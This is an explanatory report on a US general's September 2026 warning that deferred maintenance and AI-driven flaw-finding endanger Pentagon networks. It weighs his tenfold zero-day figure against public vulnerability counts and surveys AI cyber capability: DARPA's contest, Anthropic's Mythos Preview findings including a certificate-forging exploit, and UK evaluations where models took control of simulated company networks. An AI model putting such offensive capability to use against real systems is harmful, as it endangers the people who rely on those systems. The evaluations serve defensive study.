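# Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton's September 2026 warning about AI and vulnerabilities in Pentagon networks

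## What Stanton said and what he commands

On 10 September 2026, Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, the US Army officer in charge of defending the Pentagon's computer networks, told a conference in Washington that decades of deferred maintenance had left those networks in "potential peril". He said the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that have no fix yet, had grown tenfold, and that attackers could now use artificial intelligence (AI) to combine small flaws into serious intrusions. He added that the armed forces could no longer put off maintenance.

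Stanton was speaking at the 17th annual Billington CyberSecurity Summit, a three-day meeting of government security officials and their industry partners, whose theme was AI-enabled threats. DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, published the main account, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'*, the same afternoon. The Washington Post reported the warning for a general audience on 17 September. Raw Story, an American outlet, summarized the Post's article that day in *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), as did the Turkish outlet Anadolu Ajansı in *Yapay zekanın ilerlemesiyle Pentagon'un eskiyen dijital altyapısının ulusal güvenlik riski oluşturduğu iddiası*. Raw Story places Stanton's words at the summit. Neither summary mentions a separate interview with the Post, and DefenseScoop had already printed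 the main statement that both quote.

The Post's article appeared during a wider dispute over the dangers of AI. Raw Story reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that the technology could "kill us all" within a decade, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had then backed calls to slow its development. President Trump dismissed the alarm as a "hoax".

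### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. For example, a programmer may have forgotten to check the length of a message before copying it into memory, or an administrator may have left the factory password on a router. The flaw does no harm until somebody has an exploit, a working method or program that uses it to gain access or cause an effect.

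A patch is a change the software's maker issues to remove a vulnerability. It protects a machine only once someone installs it, which can take months on a large network because administrators have to find every affected machine, test the patch and often interrupt a service people are using.

Attackers can exploit a flaw before a patch exists and afterward, until the machine's owner installs it. Before the patch exists, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. The owner can then only limit the damage, for instance by switching off the affected service or disconnecting the machine from others on the network. Stanton's figure about zero-days concerns this period. (Some counts include only zero-days that attackers have already used, which makes the numbers much smaller.) Once the patch is out, the owner can end the exposure and is responsible for any further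 delay. Stanton's complaint about maintenance concerns this later period.

### The agency and the command

Stanton both directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which builds and runs much of the Pentagon's shared network, and commands the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command, which directs the network's defense. The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, so official pages use both department names when referring to the command and the network.

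DISA takes direction from the Pentagon's chief information officer, the civilian who sets the department's technology policy. In the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Defense of the Department of Defense Information Network* (2025), Stanton said DISA had roughly 20,000 people. Slightly more than half were contractors, about 6,800 were civilian employees and about 1,200 were on active military duty. He expected DISA to lose about a tenth of its people to that year's civilian workforce cuts and planned to ask the department for permission to rehire selectively.

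Much of the agency's work is physical, with contractors running fiber-optic cable and maintaining servers around the world. In March 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, senators asked what DISA does differently in wartime (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations*, 2026). Stanton answered that agency and command staff met every day to determine which parts of the network were still working and how to route around the rest. They might have to move a satellite terminal or lease a new circuit at short notice so that critical data could reach its destination.

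The command, DCDC, is younger and dates its origin to a November 2014 order from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before then, the department defended its networks mainly through inspections for administrative compliance, and each organization decided whether, how and when to make changes such as installing patches. The new headquarters, called Joint Force Headquarters-Department of Defense Information Network, was meant to bring that work under one commander. On 28 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense renamed it DCDC and made it a subordinate unified command, a standing joint headquarters under US Cyber Command.

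Raw Story incorrectly described Stanton as head of "the Army's cyber defense command." His current command covers every service. The mistake may have arisen because Stanton is an Army officer and was once deputy commanding general of Army Cyber Command, a different organization. Anadolu Ajansı gave both of his titles correctly.

The command's main power is to give orders. The department divides its network into 45 areas of operation, each under the commander or director of a military service, a combatant command or a defense agency. DCDC has what the military calls directive authority over all of them, which means it can order a defensive measure across the whole network and check whether each area has carried it out. The 45 organizations still own their equipment and are responsible for its condition. When Stanton says that "we" have postponed maintenance, he is referring to many budgets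 and local decisions, most of them outside DISA.

Stanton, who holds both posts, has argued for putting the network's builder and defender under one officer. In his 2025 prepared statement, he said that nobody can defend a network well without knowing in detail how its designers built it and how its users employ it, and that the designers need to know what attackers are trying. A single chief can also settle disputes between performance and security without sending them up two chains of command. In his *Statement for the Record* for the March hearing, Stanton (2026) wrote that the arrangement left "no daylight between the builder, the operator, and the defender". His criticism of the network's upkeep is partly criticism of an agency he has directed since October 2024, which gives the admission some weight, but the remedies he proposes would enlarge the work of both his organizations.

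### The size of the network

JFHQ-DODIN's *What is the DoDIN and Why is It So Special?* (2024), which the command issued under its old name, counts more than 15,000 classified and unclassified networks and cloud environments. It also lists more than 3.2 million endpoints (devices at the edge of a network, such as laptops), 4 million computers and 145,000 mobile devices. The command did not explain how it separated endpoints from computers, so those figures are hard to reconcile. It also gave a figure of 34 billion internet addresses, but this counts the addresses available for use and is a poor measure of how many machines need patching.

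*Scaling the Defense Frontier*, from AFCEA, an association of military communications professionals, puts the network at more than 4 million users. It also quotes Stanton's predecessor, Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, calling the network the third largest in the world. In Air University's *Terabyte of death cyberattack against DoD looms, DISA director warns*, an earlier director spoke of a 3.2 million-person network.

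The command's list of what runs over the network includes weapon systems, the maneuver of ground forces and the refueling of aircraft, as well as payroll and the shops on military bases. Some of these can tolerate an hour's interruption for an upgrade far better than others, but a flaw in even a routine administrative system may give an intruder a first foothold. The command's doctrine treats a risk to one part of the network as a risk to all of it.

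### Stanton's career

Stanton is an infantryman and a computer scientist, and his speeches draw on both backgrounds. According to his official Department of War biography, *Lieutenant General Paul T. Stanton*, he graduated from the US Military Academy at West Point in 1995 and joined the infantry. He led platoons in Italy and Germany and later commanded a company at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and in Iraq. He moved to the Army's cyber branch in 2015. He then commanded the Cyber Protection Brigade, served as deputy director of operations at US Cyber Command and, from June 2021 to July 2024, ran the Cyber Center of Excellence, the Army's main cyber school. He has a bachelor's degree from West Point, a master's from Illinois and a doctorate from Johns Hopkins, all in computer science.

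President Biden nominated Stanton for the two posts in June 2024, as GovCon Wire reported, and Stanton took over from Skinner on 4 October that year.

### The speech of 10 September

Stanton told the summit that the ways an adversary could employ AI agents were "mind-boggling in terms of the complexity". An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a network scanner. Stanton compared the problem to maneuver warfare, in which a force looks for a gap in the enemy's position and pushes through it. Hackers look for a way into a network in much the same way, and Stanton wanted the military's cyber operators to adopt what he called a "maneuverist" mindset.

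Stanton had made the comparison before. Villasana (2025) reported in *DISA director urges cyber professionals to embrace warfighting mindset at HammerCon 2025* that he told another audience to "think like a maneuverist" and described the network as a weapon system that demands rigorous training.

Stanton then turned to readiness, the military's word for whether a unit and its equipment can do their job when called on. He said everyone in the forces understands the readiness of a tank, an aircraft or a ship, but for three decades the department had not thought of its network and data in that way. As a result, it had "postponed and deferred the sustainment and maintenance of our systems to our potential peril", a practice he said should end.

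In practice, this meant operators could no longer put off patches or operating system upgrades when new versions came out. Stanton also wanted cyber operators to have standard equipment and to train until they knew it as tank crews know their tanks. When the department deployed something new, he wanted its operators to go to a range, as soldiers do with a rifle, and show they could use it before a commander relied on them.

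In the most quoted part of the speech, Stanton said zero-day vulnerabilities had multiplied "by a factor of ten, a changed order of magnitude". The remarks DefenseScoop printed don't include a starting date or a source for the figure.

Defenders rarely have time to address every vulnerability, so they have long ranked them by severity and dealt with the critical ones first. Stanton also said AI is changing which flaws matter, because attackers can use it to chain together "relatively seemingly insignificant vulnerabilities" to achieve an effect.

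That point is awkward for any defender who sets priorities, including Stanton, who warned at HammerCon in 2025 that attempting to defend everything "effectively defends nothing". The two remarks are compatible if defenders prioritize the systems on which a mission depends and take even minor flaws in those systems seriously. But this requires much more work on each protected system than fixing the critical flaws alone.

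Stanton said that static defenses would not work and that the military had to automate. But he would not allow an AI agent onto his network if the people operating it could not code, did not understand ports and protocols (the numbered channels and agreed rules by which computers exchange data) and did not know what the agent was doing. He gave the example of an infantryman in contact with the enemy, whose radio depends on a circuit that an agent has just reconfigured. The change could cut the soldier off, causing the same harm as an attack. He suggested first testing changes on a digital twin, a software copy of the network where operators can see the effects.

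### How the warning changed in retelling

DefenseScoop reported Stanton as saying that zero-days had multiplied. Raw Story's summary of the Post's article adds a cause and a location to the figure, saying that AI "has caused" a tenfold spike in vulnerabilities "across the Pentagon's aging computer networks". Anadolu Ajansı more loosely describes a tenfold increase in cybersecurity vulnerabilities alongside the rapid advance of AI.

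Raw Story also wrote that the systems had gone without major upgrades for nearly 30 years. Stanton said the department had failed for three decades to treat the network as a weapon system and had deferred its upkeep, which is compatible with many upgrades in that time, some of them late or incomplete. Raw Story attributes to Stanton the claim that the department had shortchanged maintenance to pay for advanced weapons, but DefenseScoop's account of the speech doesn't include it. Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, had made a similar point at the March hearing, saying that technology budgets served as the "bill payer" for other priorities.

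Stanton returned to the theme in a speech on 20 November, when he still held both posts. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) quotes him calling AI an "accelerant poured onto everything for which we are responsible." He said that the department had to automate its configuration changes and use agents for cyber defense, or fall behind adversaries who used AI to attack. He also said the automation depended on simplifying the network first. Neither Harper's article nor Stanton's written statement to the Senate from March mentions a tenfold rise.

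### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the September warning runs as follows:

1. The number of zero-day vulnerabilities has risen about tenfold.
2. AI finds and uses flaws faster than people can.
3. AI can combine minor flaws into an attack that none of them would permit alone.
4. The Defense Department has deferred the upkeep of its networks for three decades.

Therefore the department's networks are in potential peril, and the deferral must end.

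Stanton said most of this in his own words, but the premise about speed is background from the reporter, Drew F. Lawrence, in DefenseScoop's article. Stanton came closest to stating it in his remark about static defenses, which makes little sense unless he accepts the premise.

Even a perfectly maintained network would be open to a new zero-day on the day an attacker found it, because no patch would exist yet. Deferred maintenance matters once the maker learns of the flaw and normally issues a patch, which somebody then has to install. If discoveries rise steeply, so does this work, and an organization that was already behind falls further behind. Old equipment is the most exposed, because makers eventually stop issuing patches for old versions, and a flaw found after that date may stay open for as long as the machine is in use.

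Faster attackers make the backlog more dangerous because they leave less time between the release of a patch and the first attempt to exploit machines that lack it. Chaining adds to the danger because attackers can combine minor flaws into a serious attack, so the items left on the backlog can't be dismissed as minor.

The conclusion that there is "potential peril" is a claim about exposure. Stanton named no breach of the department's networks in the words DefenseScoop quoted, and an outsider cannot inspect the systems he was describing. The demand to end deferral also assumes that prompt patching and upgrading will do less harm than waiting. That is usually a safe assumption for an office network, but for a network that carries the radio traffic of troops under fire, it depends on how well operators can foresee the effects of each change. Stanton's example of the infantryman shows how much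 harm a bad change could do.

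## What the tenfold increase counts

### Competing versions of the figure

Stanton's argument starts from a tenfold rise, which news outlets described in four different ways. DefenseScoop reported a rise in zero-days, Raw Story reported a spike across the Pentagon's own networks, and Anadolu Ajansı reported a rise in cybersecurity flaws in general. The Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS presented the rise as a forecast in *30 Years of Neglect* (2026) and attributed the forecast to the Pentagon's "Cybersecurity Agency".

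If flaws on the Pentagon's own machines had multiplied by ten, Stanton would be admitting that the networks he is responsible for had badly deteriorated. If researchers were finding ten times as many flaws in software that everyone uses, hospitals and banks would face the same rise. If the figure was a forecast, the increase might not have happened yet.

DefenseScoop's version is the most reliable because it appeared on the day of the speech and quotes Stanton directly. The other three outlets summarized the Washington Post's article a week later. They disagree about where the rise took place and whether it had already happened, so their summaries must have introduced some of the differences. It is least likely that Stanton was making a forecast, since he called the rise "what we're up against currently".

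None of the four accounts gives a baseline, a period or a dataset for the tenfold increase, and neither does Harper's report of Stanton's remarks in November.

### Two meanings of "zero-day"

Stanton's sentence is ambiguous because "zero-day" can mean any known flaw without a patch, including one that a researcher has reported privately to the maker. Some people use the term more narrowly, only for flaws that attackers used before the patch came out.

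The two senses can give very different numbers. On 8 September 2026, two days before Stanton spoke, Microsoft patched 974 flaws in its monthly Patch Tuesday release, its largest up to then. Kapko (2026) used the narrow sense in *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities* and counted two zero-days, but in the broad sense all 974 had been zero-days until that day.

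A patch also ends a zero-day, so a record month for patches reduces the number still open. That number depends both on how fast people find flaws and on how long makers take to fix them:

Zero-days open at one time = flaws found per month × average months until a patch

Stanton's words don't show whether he meant the number of zero-days unfixed at one time or the rate at which people find them. The two can grow by different amounts. If people find 100 flaws a month and software makers take three months to fix each one, about 300 are unfixed at any time. If discoveries rise to 1,000 a month and makers work no faster, that number rises to about 3,000. If they instead fix each flaw in nine days, it stays at about 300.

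### Five things a count can measure

The word "vulnerabilities" is no more precise. A report that their number has risen could refer to any of these:

- Existing flaws: all the flaws in the software people run, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Nobody can count these directly.
- Discovered flaws: those somebody has found, including any that a criminal, a spy agency or a company is keeping to itself.
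- Disclosed flaws: those somebody has made public, usually with an entry in a catalogue.
- Exploited flaws: those attackers have used against real targets.
- Unpatched flaws on one organization's machines: those still open in its own equipment, either because no patch exists or because nobody has installed it.

The last of these also depends on the unit. A single flaw on 10,000 laptops can count as one flaw or as 10,000 repairs.

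Any of the five can rise while another falls. The number of existing flaws falls during a surge of discoveries if software makers remove old flaws faster than programmers write new ones. Disclosures can fall while discoveries rise if finders keep their findings secret, and they can rise without any new discovery when a catalogue adds old flaws it had missed. Attackers need only a few good flaws, so the number they exploit may drop even in a record year for disclosures. An organization's unpatched flaws can also fall that year if it retires an old product, but they will accumulate if it stops installing patches, even when disclosures are falling.

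To see how this bears on Stanton's warning, suppose a body of software has 10,000 undiscovered flaws and programmers add no new ones. Researchers find 100 flaws in the first year and 1,000 in each later year, and the maker promptly issues a patch for each flaw. An organization that uses all of this software can install 300 patches a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
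| Undiscovered flaws left | 9,900 | 8,900 | 7,900 |
| Patches the organization installs | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Patches it is behind | 0 | 700 | 1,400 |

Discoveries rose tenfold in the second year, yet fewer undiscovered flaws remain than after the first. The software is getting safer for anyone who installs every patch immediately, but this organization is 700 patches behind, and each of those patches reveals a flaw to attackers. At the same pace, researchers would find the last flaw in year 11. By then the organization would be almost 7,000 patches behind and would need another 23 years to catch up.

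If attackers used five of the flaws every year, the number of exploited flaws would stay the same. A newspaper could then report that vulnerabilities had risen tenfold, fallen by a tenth or not changed, depending on which count it used.

### Public counts from 2024 to 2026

Most public counts of vulnerabilities start from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each disclosed flaw a common reference number. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, totals the list's records by month. The US National Vulnerability Database republishes these records and adds analysis, such as which products a flaw affects. Poleg's *Software vulnerabilities published per month* charts the database's monthly totals.

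The main public source on flaws used in attacks is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list kept by CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* gives the number of flaws added to the list in 2024 and 2025. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) quotes a security executive's total for 2026 up to early November.

Two sources cover patches from Microsoft, one large software maker. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) uses the IT firm's own count of Microsoft's data to compare the first eleven months of 2025 and 2026. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Patches 86 Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports how many vulnerabilities Microsoft patched in September 2025, a year before Stanton's speech.

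| Count | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 as a multiple of 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to November | 36,326 | 42,369 | 106,057 | 2.5 | Epoch AI |
| National Vulnerability Database records, July | – | 3,933 | 9,919 | 2.5 | Poleg |
| Additions to CISA's exploited list | about 186 | 245 | 217 by 10 November | about 1.0 at a yearly rate | Trend Micro; Krebs |
| Microsoft flaws, January to November | – | 1,178 | 5,552 | 4.7 | KBY Technologies |
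| Microsoft flaws marked as exploited, January to November | – | 23 | 21 | 0.9 | KBY Technologies |
| Microsoft's September patch | – | 86 | 974 | 11.3 | SecurityWeek; Kapko |

Only the number of flaws in Microsoft's September patch rose tenfold. Stanton may have had that patch in mind, since it came out two days before he spoke, but the accounts of his speech don't connect him to it. A single month is also a poor basis for a trend. By KBY's count, which includes flaws published on other days of the month, Microsoft's total was 3.9 times the previous year's figure in August, 8.2 times in October and 15.7 times in November. From January to August, the last full month before the speech, it had grown only 2.4 times.

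The tenfold figure fits later months better. From September to November, Microsoft published 3,588 flaws, 10.4 times as many as the 345 it published in the same months of 2025. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find them. Krebs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes* that Adobe, Cisco, Google, Mozilla and Oracle had also credited AI-assisted research with increasing their patches.

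The wider CVE list had not grown tenfold in a year by any measure in the table, but it gained 11.2 times as many records in August 2026 (12,252) as in August 2020 (1,096). Stanton gave no baseline for his remark, and a tenfold rise in disclosures is correct over six years but not over the year before his speech.

### What lies behind the rise in disclosures

A published record shows when someone catalogued a flaw, which may be long after a programmer introduced it or a researcher found it. Poleg cautions that the count measures reporting activity. It rises when more people look for flaws, or when more organizations can issue CVE numbers or file records more readily.

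Changes in cataloguing caused much of the increase in early 2026. The list was running 46% above a February forecast by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, and Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, traced nearly all of the excess to two organizations. The code-hosting platform GitHub went from 785 records in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026, partly because it was assigning numbers to old flaws that had never had them. The security company VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that no other organization has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Gamblin concluded that software had not suddenly become less secure.

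His explanation fits the spring figures better than the autumn ones. Gamblin's revised forecast was about 65,600 records for all of 2026, and the list passed that total in September. He had expected about 5,600 records in November, but Epoch AI's data show 17,223. Filling in old records cannot easily explain a gap that large when several large makers were crediting AI with record-size batches of new fixes.

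The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database is another separate measure, the number of records awaiting analysis. Atkinson writes in *Security Stagflation* that the database's staff analyzed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Trend Micro puts disclosures that year at 48,185, so the backlog grew by roughly 6,000.

In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the database, stopped trying to analyze every record promptly. It gave priority to flaws on CISA's list and to flaws in software used by the federal government or in other critical software. It also moved unanalyzed records from before March to the lowest priority, apart from those on CISA's list. This shortened the active queue without anyone analyzing the records removed from it. Atkinson does not give the backlog's total size, so his figures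 cannot establish any growth rate, including a tenfold one.

### Flaws used in attacks

The counts of exploited flaws are the hardest to reconcile with Stanton's figure. CISA added about a third more flaws to its list in 2025 than in 2024. In 2026 it added 217 by 10 November, a rate of about 252 a year, which is only 3% more than in 2025. KBY counted 41 Microsoft entries among the additions from January to November 2026, compared with 38 in the same months of 2025 and 34 in 2024.

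Microsoft's own labels show the same pattern. The company marked one in 51 of its flaws as exploited in the first eleven months of 2025 and one in 264 in the same months of 2026. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told Kapko that AI-assisted discovery was "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". Stanton's point about chaining answers this directly, because it implies that flaws nobody would bother to exploit alone may matter in combination.

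Google's researchers publish a yearly tally of zero-days used in attacks, which would be the most direct way to test the narrow sense of Stanton's claim. The 2026 tally cannot be complete until the year ends, so no one could use it to check the figure in September.

CISA adds a flaw to its list only when it has evidence of an attack, and a careful spy may use a flaw for years without leaving any. Each flaw adds one entry whether it was used against one company or thousands, so attacks through known flaws can increase while the number of exploited flaws hardly changes. Atkinson cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which exploiting a vulnerability became the most common way into a network for the first time.

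Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research program at Trend Micro, interpreted Microsoft's November patch similarly. Otto (2026) reported in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* that Childs saw fewer zero-days used in attacks but no sign of less exploitation overall. He attributed this to AI being better at working backward from a patch to the flaw it fixes than at finding and exploiting flaws in software whose code is secret.

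### Unpatched flaws inside an organization

Raw Story applies the figure to flaws on the Pentagon's own machines, for which there is no public count. The nearest substitute is Verizon's data on other organizations, again as Atkinson reports them. The median organization faced roughly 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier, and the average time to fully resolve one rose from 32 days to 43. Multiplied together, the two increases suggest that about twice as many vulnerabilities were open at any one time, far short of a tenfold increase. The estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average.

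Fixing ten times as many flaws may also take less than ten times as much work. KBY points out that Windows installs all of a month's fixes in one cumulative update, so a machine with 1,000 open Windows flaws may need the same update as a machine with 100. Products that administrators patch separately, such as Microsoft's SharePoint and Exchange servers, take more sorting and scheduling.

### How much weight the figure can bear

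Critics have good reason to call Stanton's figure imprecise. He gave no baseline, and the only year-over-year increase in the table to exceed tenfold is for one company's patches in one month. The figures for zero-days in the narrow sense were flat. If he meant that attackers were using ten times as many zero-days as a year earlier, nothing in the public record supported that then or has since.

Stanton may have been relying on classified data. His command can check whether each part of the Pentagon's network has carried out an order to patch, so he presumably has better figures for its unpatched flaws than any outsider. Intelligence agencies may also know of foreign zero-days that won't appear on CISA's list for years. But he didn't cite such data in the published remarks, and he could have given a start date and said what he was counting without revealing anything secret. His position makes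 the figure worth taking seriously as a sign of concern, but it doesn't help outsiders determine which quantity rose.

The other reply is that Stanton was speaking of scale. He did add that the order of magnitude had changed, and people often use that phrase to mean only that the nearest power of ten is different. On that reading, any rise of about 3.2 to 32 times would count as tenfold. Microsoft's 4.7-fold rise would qualify, as would the CVE list's total for August 2026, which was 3.5 times that of a year earlier, but the counts of exploited flaws still would not.

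The tenfold increase is also more plausible for "zero-days" in the broad sense than the published counts suggest. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had identified more than 10,000 flaws in the two highest severity bands by 22 May, not all of them public. The whole CVE list gained about 19,600 records in those bands during 2025. Atkinson notes that less than 1% of the flaws the project had found were patched as of Anthropic's initial report in May. Nearly all the rest were zero-days in the broad sense. Nobody publishes a total for flaws that have been found but not yet patched, but the number known to researchers and makers could plausibly have risen tenfold.

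Such flaws become dangerous if attackers find them independently before a patch is ready, and they create work for network owners once the patch is ready. Stanton's figure most plausibly describes the growing number of these flaws to fix. It gives little support to the idea that zero-day attacks have multiplied. If Childs is right about how attackers use AI, the larger risk comes after makers release patches, when the Pentagon's habit of deferring maintenance would do the most damage.

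## How AI speeds the search for flaws and their use in attacks

A growing list of flaws does the most harm when attackers can use them before owners install fixes, so Stanton's warning depends on AI speeding up attacks as well as discovery. Tests from 2025 and 2026 strongly support this for individual programs and simulated networks. The evidence from real attacks is more limited, dates mostly from autumn 2026, and mainly concerns old weaknesses.

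### How an AI agent looks for a flaw

An AI agent searches for flaws much as a human reviewer does. For example, it might read the code for a website that stores private documents and work out what the program should forbid, such as opening someone else's document. It finds that the code for deleting and renaming documents first checks who owns them, but the code for printing them seems to skip the check, so it guesses that any user could print any document.

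The agent then tests the guess on a private copy of the program. It creates two accounts and tries to print one user's document from the other's account. If the document prints, the agent has confirmed the flaw and can write a report explaining how to reproduce it. If the program refuses, perhaps because earlier code checks who owns the document, the agent drops the guess.

Before language models, the main automated method was fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for a crash. Fuzzing costs little to run and doesn't require understanding the program. It also raises few false alarms, because a crash is evidence that something is wrong. But it would probably miss the printing flaw, since a program that prints the wrong person's document doesn't crash.

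Fuzzers also struggle with exact conditions. Suppose the faulty code runs only when four bytes of the input hold one particular value. Four bytes can hold 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different values, and a fuzzer making 10,000 purely random attempts a second would need about five days to make that many attempts. An agent reading the code can see the required value. Better fuzzers get past some of these conditions by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches. An agent can also run a fuzzer as one of its tools.

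Human experts can find both kinds of flaw, but an expert may spend days on one unfamiliar component. Software makers have therefore had to choose which code experts review. An AI agent can read the rest, and its operator can run many copies at once.

The testing step matters because language models easily produce bug reports that are plausible but wrong. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a "deluge" of poor AI-written reports reaching the maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many maintainers are volunteers, and each false report takes time they could have spent on a real flaw.

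### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test systems that both find and fix software flaws. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to do both in real C and Java software. The organizers planted flaws in the code so they could count the ones the systems missed.

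Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Together their systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA has published two sets of success rates for this result. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, which gives 77% found and 61% patched. Its written results give 86% and 68%, which fit a total of 63, the number of challenges given in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* from ARPA-H, the federal health research agency. The written results also describe the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems had identified, but 43 out of 54 is 80%.

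On either total, the systems missed between a seventh and a quarter of the planted flaws. They still did much better than in the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37% and patched 25%, according to DARPA's written results.

The systems also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java but none of the six in C, a language widely used in operating systems and network equipment. The sample is small, but it suggests that the systems were less reliable at repairing flaws than at finding them.

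DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with the bounties companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they were, because a successful task could mean proving that a flaw exists, patching it or assessing someone else's report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Computing and model fees for the final totaled $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws the systems found. A single team would have spent less, since the total includes seven teams duplicating one another's work.

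Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second in the contest, reported that its system made more than 100,000 requests to language models and was over 90% accurate. The contest's systems are now open source, so attackers can download them as easily as defenders can. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they cost far less to run than the newest commercial models.

### Flaws in widely used software

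By late 2024, Google's Big Sleep project had shown that an AI agent could find a new flaw in important software. Its researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and browsers, and asked it to look for related mistakes left behind. The agent found a memory error, which SQLite's developers fixed before it reached an official release. The researchers then tested the code with automatically generated inputs, a method called fuzzing, for about 150 processor-hours without finding the same error. In August 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found 20 more flaws. The agent found and reproduced each one without help, but a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them.

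The largest published results come from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic (2026) judged that models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to large software makers and other companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. The program began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

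Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May it had these results:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model reported | 23,019 |
| Those the model rated high or critical in severity | 6,202 |
| Those that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Real flaws that were also high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

About one in ten of the checked reports was therefore a false alarm. Another 28% described real flaws that were less severe than the model had estimated. A software maker that relied on the model's ratings without checking them would spend more than a third of its most urgent effort on reports that didn't warrant it.

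Six independent security firms did most of the checking, which makes the figures more credible than a company's own assessment of its product. But Anthropic did not explain how it chose the 1,752, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The results also don't show what share of flaws were missed, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains.

People still did much of the work after a flaw was found. Anthropic or one of the firms reproduced each problem, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed report for the maintainers. The maintainers then had to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. The maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

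Anthropic said that number was low because most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers conventionally have before the finder publishes a flaw, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The company concluded that the speed of checking, reporting and patching flaws now limits progress, whereas the speed of finding them used to.

Software makers that run the model on their own code can avoid some of these delays. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Anthropic model. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Stanton gave the same multiple in September, but the published accounts of his speech don't link the two figures.

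Mythos Preview can also build exploits. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices, and wrote an exploit to forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to host a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

### Attacks on simulated networks

An intruder needs more than one flaw in one program to take over an organization's network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests whether models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. It also sets narrower tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. On the expert-level versions of these narrower tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, and OpenAI's previous model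 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

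In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute responded by building harder simulations. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

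Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. AISI did not deliberately build in an attack path. The models started with a connection to the network but no account, and tried to gain administrative control of the research systems. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

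In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At those prices, an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

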